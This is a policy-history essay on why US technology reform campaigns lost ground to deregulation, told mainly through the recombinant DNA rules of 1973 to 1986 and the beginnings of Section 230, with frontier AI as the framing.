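# Why technology reform movements lost ground to deregulation, and what that suggests for frontier AI

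## What counts as losing ground, and what theories of lobbying predict

Technology regulation is the body of statutes, agency rules and court decisions that govern how people build, sell and use a technology. In the United States, many of these rules start when scientists, consumer groups, officials or rival firms ask Congress, a federal agency or a state for binding rules. Opponents, usually including the companies that would have to comply, ask for weaker rules or none, and they often win. Between the 1970s and the 2020s, campaigns for public rules lost wholly or in large part on gene-splicing research, internet companies' liability for what their users post, online privacy, over-the-counter derivatives (a class of privately traded financial contracts), and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike). The campaign for air bags in cars won. Since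 2024 there has been a similar contest over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

### Reform coalitions and deregulatory waves

A reform coalition is the set of groups, officials, experts and firms that press for binding public rules on a technology, whether or not they coordinate. Political scientists usually use a narrower definition. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines an advocacy coalition as people who share core beliefs about a policy and coordinate their behavior "in a non-trivial manner". The broader definition suits a history of defeats better, because a regulator and a consumer group can want the same rule for years without planning together, and this lack of coordination may be part of why they lose.

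A deregulatory wave is a period in which government removes, blocks or declines to create rules across several industries at once. Roberta Karmel (1979), a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, told an audience that July that a "deregulation bug" was reaching epidemic proportions in Washington, with the President, Congress and even some agencies competing to devise programs for reducing regulation. President Jimmy Carter also held that markets alone could not deliver a safe workplace or a healthy environment, so a wave does not require a government that is hostile to rules in general.

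Deregulation usually means repealing rules, but it also covers declining to make a rule, as government did with software, and granting immunity from lawsuits. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that federal law has never properly defined who pays when software causes harm, so license agreements and private settlements mostly decide. Section 230, a 1996 statute, grants immunity by shielding internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. In both cases, people who wanted enforceable duties failed to get them, even though no rule was repealed.

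Whether a reform movement lost ground is separate from whether it deserved to win. A reform coalition can be right about a danger and wrong about the remedy, and the public can benefit when regulation is defeated. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, controlled fares and entry into the American airline business for four decades and used that power to keep new airlines out and fares up. Travelers had little reason to regret its closure in 1985.

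### Five outcomes

Reformers lose ground when Congress, an agency or a court settles the rules without giving them an effective say, or removes rules they had already won. A campaign can end in five ways, four of which count as losing.

- *Blocked.* A proposal for binding rules reaches a legislature or an agency and dies there. Senator Amy Klobuchar's 2021 bill to remove Section 230 immunity for health misinformation had stalled by 2023.
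- *Displaced by self-regulation.* Standards that an industry or profession sets and polices itself take the place of a statute. In 2001 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, dropped its request for an online privacy law and left websites to write their own privacy policies.
- *Overridden by preemption.* A federal law or rule cancels state or local law on the same subject. Congress's 2003 law on spam email wiped out most of a tougher California statute before it took effect.
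- *Reversed after passage.* Reformers win a rule and then lose it. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017.
- *Held.* The rule takes effect and survives attempts to undo it, as the air bag requirement did.

These can overlap, and the verdict depends on when one looks. An observer in 2016 would have put net neutrality under "held".

Displacement by self-regulation is the most debatable kind of lost ground. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a free-market institute in London, argues that people usually make rules through voluntary action, so a market without state regulation still has plenty of rules. That seems right, but voluntary schemes have a mixed record. CSIS reports that many businesses joined a federal program for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Airlines did much better. They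 send anonymous incident reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, rather than to their competitors or regulator, and the system has helped make commercial aviation markedly safer. Reporting this way removes the main reason companies stay silent, which is fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. But airlines already answer to a strong regulator, so their scheme is weak evidence that voluntary schemes can replace a statute.

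Much of the American fight over technology rules is about which level of government gets to write them. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two kinds of preemption. It is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law, and implied when courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it because federal rules fill the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

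A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to, and it is not always clear from the text which one it is. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred an injured driver's state-law claim over a car without a driver's air bag, even though the express language of the auto safety statute did not bar it. Federal regulators had wanted car makers to have a choice among several kinds of automatic protection, and a state duty to install air bags would have defeated that aim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a similar claim about rear seatbelts go ahead because giving car makers a choice was not an important goal of that rule. So a reform coalition can win a federal safety standard and learn in court, years later, that it also keeps states from requiring more.

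Supporters of preemption want one national rule and trust expert federal agencies to write it. Opponents want states to experiment and to stay answerable to local voters. Reformers lose ground when preemption replaces a state law with a weaker federal rule or with no rule at all, but not when a strict federal rule replaces fifty weak state ones.

### What three theories lead one to expect

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. They assumed that people in politics act on layers of belief: deep values, then a "policy core" of convictions about one policy area, then narrower views about details. The framework predicts that allies will agree on the core and argue over the rest, and that they will give up details before they admit a weakness in the core. A coalition of reformers could therefore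 survive an argument about deadlines or penalties, but would be expected to break up over whether binding rules are needed at all. The evidence that coalitions are this stable is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt cite some studies in which coalitions held together and others in which members defected.

In the framework's original form, a major policy change required a large disturbance from outside the policy area, such as an economic crisis or a change of government, though the disturbance was never enough by itself. Later versions added other routes: a shock inside the area, learning, and a negotiated settlement. In every version some coalition has to exploit the opening, but the framework explains little about how. A related hypothesis, more useful here, is that a program's core should not change while the coalition that created it holds power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction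 imposes a change. Preemption is a clear example of that exception. The hypothesis also implies that a rule adopted by a friendly agency majority should be in danger as soon as the majority changes.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) emphasizes timing. In Kingdon's multiple streams framework, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately. Occasionally a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, opening a short "policy window" in which a rule can pass. People who miss it must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close unused because attention jumps to another problem. Reformers therefore need a finished proposal before an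 accident or scandal creates demand for one.

An accident may not open a policy window at all. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect of a dramatic event depends on existing public interest, on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether organized groups are ready to use it. An issue that reaches the agenda may still not lead to new policy. Later scholars separate the window in which lawmakers take up an issue from the one in which they decide it, when vetoes and party numbers matter much more. Corporate scandals can similarly rouse the public, but the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, an interview with two scholars of the subject, describes their record of leading to new policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

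Kingdon's account is too flexible, because whenever a bill passes, one can say that a window was open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis support the framework, but in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* they concede that critics have found many applications loose, with authors using the same terms without sharing definitions. It is safer to ask whether visible harm came before or after the decision, which anyone can answer from the dates.

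In the late 1970s, James Q. Wilson sent students into government agencies to test the theory that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate, work that led to *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Its typology, as Wilson's former student Paul Quirk summarizes it in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), sorts policies by whether their benefits and their costs are concentrated on a few or spread over many. A safety rule typically imposes concentrated costs on a handful of firms and gives diffuse benefits to millions of people, most of whom will never know that the rule saved them. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because somebody has to organize the beneficiaries. The Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron argues in the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* that such policies usually don't pass when only the opponents are organized.

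An exemption or a grant of immunity reverses the distribution of costs and benefits, giving a few firms the benefit and spreading a small cost across the public. Wilson calls this client politics, the easiest kind to win. Cameron lists moving quickly and burying the provision in a large bill, where few people will notice it, as tactics that suit it. Wilson's typology thus predicts both the failure of regulation and the passage of immunity.

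Reformers can overcome this disadvantage in two ways. A shock can rouse the unorganized public for a while, though opponents can respond by asking for more study until attention fades, which tends to work. Public interest generally subsides within a month of an American mass shooting, according to Maricopa Community Colleges, and universal background checks for gun buyers have failed to become law despite support above 90 percent in polls. The more durable way is to find an organized group that gains from the rule. Supporters of freer trade have won by lining up exporters, with their workers and suppliers, against the protected industries. Cameron also corrects Wilson by arguing that politics partly determines who pays and who benefits, since lawmakers can redesign a bill to create winners. Business alignment therefore has to be checked in each case, not inferred from the type of policy.

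### Six questions for every case

The three theories yield six questions, each of which the historical record can answer.

1. Was the reform coalition split, and over what? A split over whether to have binding rules should do more damage than one over their details.
2. Which framing dominated? Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, for example safety, free speech, jobs or competition with a rival country.
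3. Did visible harm come before the decision or after it?
4. Did business stand united against the rule, or did some firms stand to gain from it?
5. Whose expertise did lawmakers trust?
6. Where did reformers lodge their gains (a statute, an agency rule, a state law), and who had the power to undo them there?

Framing and expertise have the least theoretical support. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith treated technical information as a resource that coalitions use to win arguments and rally supporters, whereas it hardly matters in Wilson's typology. At least one result about AI suggests that framing matters. Schiff's 2024 study, which Signé summarizes, found that public attention on social media leads congressional attention when people discuss AI's economic side but not when they discuss its ethics, even though lawmakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing. This finding concerns congressional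 attention, which is several steps short of legislation.

The sixth question depends on the venue, meaning any body that can make or undo a rule: Congress, an agency, a court, a state or a city. Advocates on every side look for a friendly one. Reformers who fail in Congress often turn to an agency or a state, where winning is easier, but a new agency majority or an act of Congress can reverse the gain.

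### Why one rule that survived belongs in the comparison

Even if business was united against reform in all five defeats, that would not show that united opposition predicts defeat, because it might be just as common when reformers win. Industry fights most rules that would cost it money, including many that pass. To learn whether a feature of these defeats goes with losing, we also need to know whether it was present when reformers won.

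The claim about shocks has the same problem. A defeat that followed a shock would show that a shock isn't always enough to bring change. But testing whether a shock is necessary requires cases in which the rules did change, and a list of defeats has none.

The air bag rule partly fills that gap. Any feature it shared with all five defeats cannot be enough by itself to defeat a campaign. A feature that all five defeats had and the air bag rule lacked is a possible explanation, but probably one of several, because a single surviving rule will differ from the defeats in many ways. Statistical studies of lobbying and protest cover far more campaigns in far less detail, and they can help to choose among these explanations.

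## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to no statute, 1973 to 1986

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from two different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at specific points and leave sticky ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can join a frog gene, for example, to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the frog gene whenever it divides. Most of the early work used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of the scientists who developed the technique worried that a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene, or DNA from a tumor virus, could escape and infect people. When they raised the concern in 1973 and 1974, nobody knew how likely this was.

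These scientists started the campaign for safety rules. By late 1977 many of them were lobbying to keep the rules out of federal law.

### A pause and a meeting, 1973 to 1975

The first objection came in 1971, after Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to protest. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the project. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, an informal summer research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy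 put Berg in charge of the study.

In July 1974 Berg and ten co-signers, among them Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's double helix, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signers also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. The pause had no legal force, but laboratories around the world observed it.

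The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director later that year, wrote the most detailed account of it, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports that Berg chose the roughly 150 molecular biologists who attended, about 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file nothing until the end. The participants tried to match precautions to risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted "biological containment", which meant crippling the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory.

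On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government would insist on a say. In Fredrickson's view, this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted to resume work under safeguards, assigning most experiments a level of containment and keeping a few off limits. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voiced concern that the recommendations might become legislation.

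Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in a letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Attendees at the meeting did not formally discuss the letter.

### Guidelines that bound only funded research

The day after Asilomar, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory precautions (P-1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers (P-4). Riskier experiments also required biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant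 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that at the second level of biological containment, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH could enforce the Guidelines only by withdrawing grants, which was a serious threat to a university biologist but not to a company working with its own money. Other federal research agencies agreed to apply the same rules to the work they paid for, but the rules still didn't bind private industry. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, told a House subcommittee in March 1977 that there was an "urgent need" to extend the Guidelines, in an enforceable form, to work without federal money. In the prepared text that the House Committee on Science and Technology printed in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), Singer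 added that NIH should not enforce them itself because it was a principal sponsor of the research.

Critics also objected to who had written the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that the NIH advisory committee had one non-scientist among its 16 members, and that a Stanford researcher working with recombinant DNA led the subcommittee that drafted the Guidelines. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and a member of Science for the People, compared this to "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts."

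Fredrickson held a public hearing on the draft in February 1976, though the law did not require one and many scientists resented it. But he admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH's drafters consulted too few specialists in infectious disease and included no procedure for revising the rules. The Guidelines therefore barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

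### Cambridge writes its own rules

On the day NIH issued the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P-3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was a longtime opponent of the university, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’* recalls that he had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. Vellucci warned that organisms might escape their makers' control. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, also opposed the research.

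The council asked for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and MIT agreed to stop only P-3 work. Meanwhile, a citizens' review board studied the question. Its members, none of whom worked in the field, included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between Wald and the virologist David Baltimore, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). They then recommended that the research resume. In February 1977, over Vellucci's opposition, the council passed an ordinance that applied the NIH Guidelines with slightly stricter conditions. Unlike the federal rules, it covered every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work.

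Singer praised the board's report to Congress, saying it should quiet doubts about the public's ability to deal with complex technical issues. But Harvard's researchers believed the moratorium had let a University of California group beat them to a discovery, and Harvard set out to prevent other cities from imposing moratoriums of their own.

Several other towns and states considered rules. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, which Governor Hugh Carey vetoed in the summer of 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University among the lobbyists. Zinder had been on the committee that called for the 1974 pause.

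### The federal bills of 1977

By the spring of 1977 a federal law looked almost certain. A committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, concluded that only a new statute could extend the Guidelines to every laboratory, and the Carter administration turned the committee's advice into a bill. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee, later wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and a clear majority of scientists all thought the Guidelines were sound and should bind everyone.

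Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1. It required a license for every facility and advance registration of every project, public or private. In *Information Item No. 51*, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), a government patent lawyer called the registration requirement precedent-setting and warned universities that the bill did not protect the confidential information they would have to hand over. Kennedy, who had other reservations, asked on the Senate floor whether people outside biomedical research should make up a majority of the decision-makers, and his committee rewrote the bill along those lines. The House alternative came from Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the health subcommittee. It left control with the Secretary of HEW, the department that included NIH.

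| Bill | Who would regulate | Room for stricter local rules |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | HEW Secretary | Yes, if the Secretary finds the local rule at least as strict as the federal one |
| S. 1217 as revised, July 1977 | Presidential commission of 11, six of whom had never worked in biological research | Broad |
| Rogers's House bill (H.R. 7897), 1977 | HEW Secretary, with a 17-member advisory committee | Only if the local rule is stricter and also necessary to protect health or the environment |
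| Two-year House bill, 1978 | HEW Secretary | Same test as in H.R. 7897 |

Both of the main 1977 bills provided for inspections. That summer, Sullivan reported in the New York Times article *Legislating the Laboratories* that one bill set fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other set fines of up to $50,000. The Senate committee estimated that the commission, its staff and 50 federal inspectors would cost $3.6 million in the first year.

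Scientific societies objected more to the commission than to the safety standards, which would have been the NIH Guidelines in any case. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis biologist and recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, complained that the commission would create a costly new bureaucracy and give control to people who did not understand the research. Others feared that the bill's definition of recombinant DNA could let regulators control other kinds of genetics.

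### The evidence that changed scientists' minds

While Congress worked on these bills, many of the scientists who had raised the alarm decided the danger was much smaller than they had feared. They had three main kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

The most important concerned *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most laboratories used. It came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about it. Tests on human volunteers presented there supported the belief that K-12 could not establish itself in the human gut. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the meeting, reported to Fredrickson that the participants had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Specialists in infectious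 disease, whose absence Fredrickson had regretted in 1976, had a leading part in this judgment.

The conclusion covered only the risk of K-12 causing an epidemic. It did not address harm to an individual laboratory worker or the risks of other bacteria. Some participants also wrote to Fredrickson afterward to say that the group had not agreed on whether K-12 might pass its plasmids to wild strains that do live in people.

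In a second line of work, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a version of K-12 that could multiply only under special laboratory conditions, to make the strain safer still. His view carried extra weight because in 1974 he had asked for tighter restrictions than Berg's group proposed, and had stopped some of his own experiments.

The third kind of evidence came from Cohen and his Stanford colleague Shing Chang, who tested whether living bacteria could splice DNA without a scientist's help. In *E. coli* cells that produced one of the standard cutting enzymes, the enzyme cut DNA and the cells' own repair machinery joined the pieces, including fragments of mouse DNA. If such combinations already occurred in nature, the laboratory versions were less novel than people had supposed. But the researchers had treated the cells to make them take up the DNA, and the experiment did not measure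 how often such splicing happened outside a laboratory. It was therefore weaker evidence about risk than the K-12 studies, although it proved useful in lobbying.

On October 17, 1977, one of those who had called for the pause wrote in a letter that more than three years of experience had changed his assessment of the risks. He said his original concern "is not supported by presently available evidence" and called the House bill "unwarranted and unnecessary". Signers of the 1974 letter also worked on a joint statement to the same effect, and considered recommending that HEW apply the Guidelines to everyone under existing public health law. So they objected to a new statute and a new regulator, but not necessarily to uniform rules.

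By then the argument about safety had become partly an argument about freedom of research. In the summer of 1977, 277 scientists at two Gordon Conferences signed protests against the legislation. One of the petitions came from specialists in nucleic acids, the field whose 1973 conference had first asked for an inquiry. Sullivan opened his article with the Soviet Union's destruction of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, and Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that might have been expected to support regulation, made the same comparison. Zinder told senators that church and state control of thought had produced some of the "sorriest chapters in human history". Sullivan thought the Soviet parallel was questionable, because the bills dealt with what was safe and not with what was true. That seems right to me—

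none of the bills told scientists what to conclude—but the comparison made a commission of outsiders much harder to defend.

### How the bills failed

Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA and the reformers had no accident to point to, so their case for a law rested on a possible danger that the people best known for warning of it now discounted. Kennedy put off action on S. 1217 in September 1977. The House bill stalled in committee, partly because Rogers and the committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, disliked each other, according to Xconomy. Zimmerman blamed the bill's level of detail, which gave members dozens of procedural points to amend.

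A scandal then gave the reformers a second chance. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again, but the university's safety committee and NIH did not learn the facts for months. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned the scientists and Fredrickson about it in November 1977, and told the researchers that if regulation came, they would have brought it on their colleagues. But Stevenson did not want a law as strict as S. 1217, and the breach had harmed no one. Fredrickson left the hearing convinced that he would have to give up on self-regulation unless Congress passed a mild law overriding local rules within six months.

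Such a bill appeared early in 1978. It would have applied the NIH containment rules to everyone for two years, with civil fines of $5,000, and set up a study commission with no regulatory powers. The HEW Secretary could have loosened the rules as evidence came in. Fredrickson endorsed it. Halvorson also favored moderate legislation, so both NIH and a leader of the previous year's opposition could now accept a statute.

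The remaining dispute was over preemption, or whether federal law should override local rules. Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause, then drafted its own bill at Staggers's request. Chira's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called the version that reached the House in 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Harvard argued that researchers should not have to choose a university by its local regulations or answer to several sets of inspectors. Environmental groups wanted cities to keep the power that Cambridge had used, and Kennedy agreed.

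Chira reported that, according to knowledgeable aides, many influential senators did not support Kennedy's position and his bill would probably not pass the Senate without some preemption. In May 1978 Kennedy and Stevenson asked HEW to apply the Guidelines to everyone under section 361 of the public health law, the communicable disease provision, as the Environmental Defense Fund had suggested in 1976. HEW's lawyers advised that doing so might exceed the Secretary's authority. Congress adjourned that autumn without a floor vote in either chamber on any of the bills.

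The split among reformers was therefore more damaging than a disagreement over details. Many of the scientists had left the coalition over whether to have a new law, and those who remained disagreed about whether a federal law should allow stricter state and local rules. Some scientists stayed with the environmental groups. When the Environmental Defense Fund (1976) and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned HEW for federal rules, they included a letter from Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist who had attended Asilomar. Watson went furthest the other way, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his campaign against any legislation from 1975 onward.

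Universities did more of the visible lobbying against strict rules than companies did. Drug and biotechnology firms, including Eli Lilly and Cetus, sent witnesses to the House hearings, and one of industry's main concerns was keeping its data secret. Firms had little reason to lead a campaign for regulation, and they did not need to defeat the bills themselves because scientists whose expertise lawmakers trusted had already argued against them.

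### What replaced a statute

NIH's revised Guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and included a procedure for further changes. Pamela Lippe of the environmental group Friends of the Earth had called the proposed revision an attempt to soften the standards before a law could lock them in. NIH replied that work on the revision had begun before the latest bill existed.

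HEW Secretary Joseph Califano made concessions to the critics in exchange. He took over appointments to the advisory committee and added more non-scientists. Berg and others protested because, according to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laypeople would not understand the issues. He also asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers over private laboratories.

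Later in 1979 NIH scientists published the most direct test of the original fear, an experiment that an opponent had sued unsuccessfully in 1977 to prevent. They inserted the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened K-12 bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Some other preparations, made of DNA with two copies of the viral genome end to end, did cause infections when injected, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. Most biologists found the results reassuring, but a few critics pointed to the exceptions.

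NIH relaxed the rules again in January 1980, when it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Some of Asilomar's organizers now wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson resisted, and the Guidelines survived in a much looser form. Companies such as Genentech and Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production to the committee. This suited them because it gave them the credibility of a public review without licenses or inspectors.

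In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a living microorganism could be patented if a person had made it. Ananda Chakrabarty had developed the microorganism, an oil-eating bacterium, at General Electric using older methods of transferring plasmids. Opponents, including a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, had warned the Court about the dangers of genetic engineering. The majority left those concerns to Congress and the executive branch, but Congress had already dropped the subject. Four months after the ruling, Genentech went public, and its share price doubled almost immediately.

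Rifkin had more success under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. In 1983 NIH approved a test in which University of California scientists would spray crops with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test. An appeals court agreed in 1985 that NIH had not assessed the effects adequately, but it lifted the judge's ban on NIH approving other releases. The field tests went ahead in 1987. The suit delayed the test and led to a better assessment, which is about as much as a procedural statute can provide.

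In June 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which stated that existing laws were broadly sufficient and that agencies should regulate the products of genetic engineering according to their characteristics rather than the technique that made them. FDA would handle food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and plant pests, and EPA pesticides and certain other microbes. This subjected private companies to regulation, which the 1976 Guidelines had not done, but only where an older statute applied. An interagency committee was supposed to keep the system consistent. Fredrickson reported that by 1990 EPA had announced it would stop attending until the committee was reformed.

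An official who favored looser rules could change most of the controls the reformers kept. NIH could relax its Guidelines without asking Congress, and did so three times by the early 1980s. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law, but Cambridge's ordinance did, and it lasted. The city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so Harvard's fear that local rules would drive research away looks exaggerated, at least for rules as mild as Cambridge's.

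### Sound updating or self-interest?

Berg and Fredrickson thought the system had worked. Scientists faced an unknown risk, paused, gathered evidence and relaxed the rules when the evidence was reassuring. Fredrickson noted in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared in the fifteen years since. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, makes a similar case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that the precautions delayed research by at most two or three years, and considers them prudent given what anyone knew in 1975. On this view, a licensing commission would have been unnecessary once the uncertainty had passed.

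The historian Susan Wright and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky are more skeptical. Wright's *Molecular Politics* argues that Asilomar defined the problem as a technical one, which put biologists at the center of every later decision and suited both elite researchers and industry. Krimsky and others, as Yi summarizes them, fault the meeting for leaving out ethical and social questions. Stanford already had a commercial interest, having applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew of the application before Asilomar. The insulin race showed that competition could tempt good laboratories to break the rules. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued more broadly that people whose careers depend on a technology have a reason to be optimistic about it.

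But self-interest does not explain everything. The infectious disease specialists at Falmouth had less at stake in gene splicing than the molecular biologists, and they were, if anything, more confident that K-12 was safe. Curtiss first asked for stricter rules and later vouched for his weakened strain. Decades of experience have supported their judgment about routine laboratory work, which is hard to attribute to anyone's bias.

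The skeptics' stronger argument is about who should have enforced the rules. Evidence that K-12 was harmless was a good reason to relax containment, which the 1978 bill would have let the HEW Secretary do, but it was a weaker reason to leave private laboratories outside any enforceable rule while evidence on other organisms was still coming in. Supporters of the outcome can reply that little was lost if the risk was low. That reply has held up well, but in 1978 it depended on a finding about one strain of bacteria, and the people best placed to judge how far that finding applied to other organisms were the ones the law would have regulated.

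## Online speech and Section 230: immunity for internet companies, 1995 to 1998

Congress debated recombinant DNA for two years without passing anything, but in February 1996 it passed two measures on online speech at once. One made it a crime to send or show indecent material to minors over the internet. The other, Section 230, gave internet companies immunity. By the end of 1997, the Supreme Court had struck down the core of the first measure, and a federal appeals court had read Section 230 more broadly than its wording required.

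Two groups lost ground. Family and anti-pornography organizations got the indecency ban passed, but the courts struck it down. People libeled or harassed by anonymous users lost the right to sue the company that carried the messages, and few of them probably knew that Congress was deciding this.

### Publishers, distributors and the Prodigy ruling

American libel law has long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper chooses and edits what it prints, so it is liable for a libel much as the writer is. A bookstore or newsstand cannot read everything it sells, so it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that an item was defamatory.

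Online services did not fit either category well. In the early 1990s CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL) sold dial-up access to news, email and bulletin boards where subscribers posted messages. The first important ruling, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), concerned a gossip newsletter about journalism that an outside contractor wrote and uploaded to CompuServe. The makers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe. A federal judge in New York found that CompuServe had no more editorial control over the gossip newsletter than a newsstand would, and no reason to know what was in it. The judge therefore treated CompuServe as a distributor and ruled in its favor.

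*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* reached the opposite result in May 1995. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud in a share offering, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy, which marketed itself as a family service, published content guidelines, ran software that screened for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. A New York trial judge held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, and so potentially liable for any libel among the roughly 60,000 messages its users posted each day.

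Together, the rulings penalized moderation, because a service would be treated like a newsstand if it removed nothing but like a newspaper if it tried to keep obscenities away from children. The Prodigy decision came from a single trial judge and bound no other court, but no service wanted to be the next defendant. The case was also awkward for supporters of strict liability, because the anonymous critic was at least partly right. Regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont from the securities industry in 1996, and its leaders later pleaded guilty to fraud.

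### Exon's ban and the Cox-Wyden alternative

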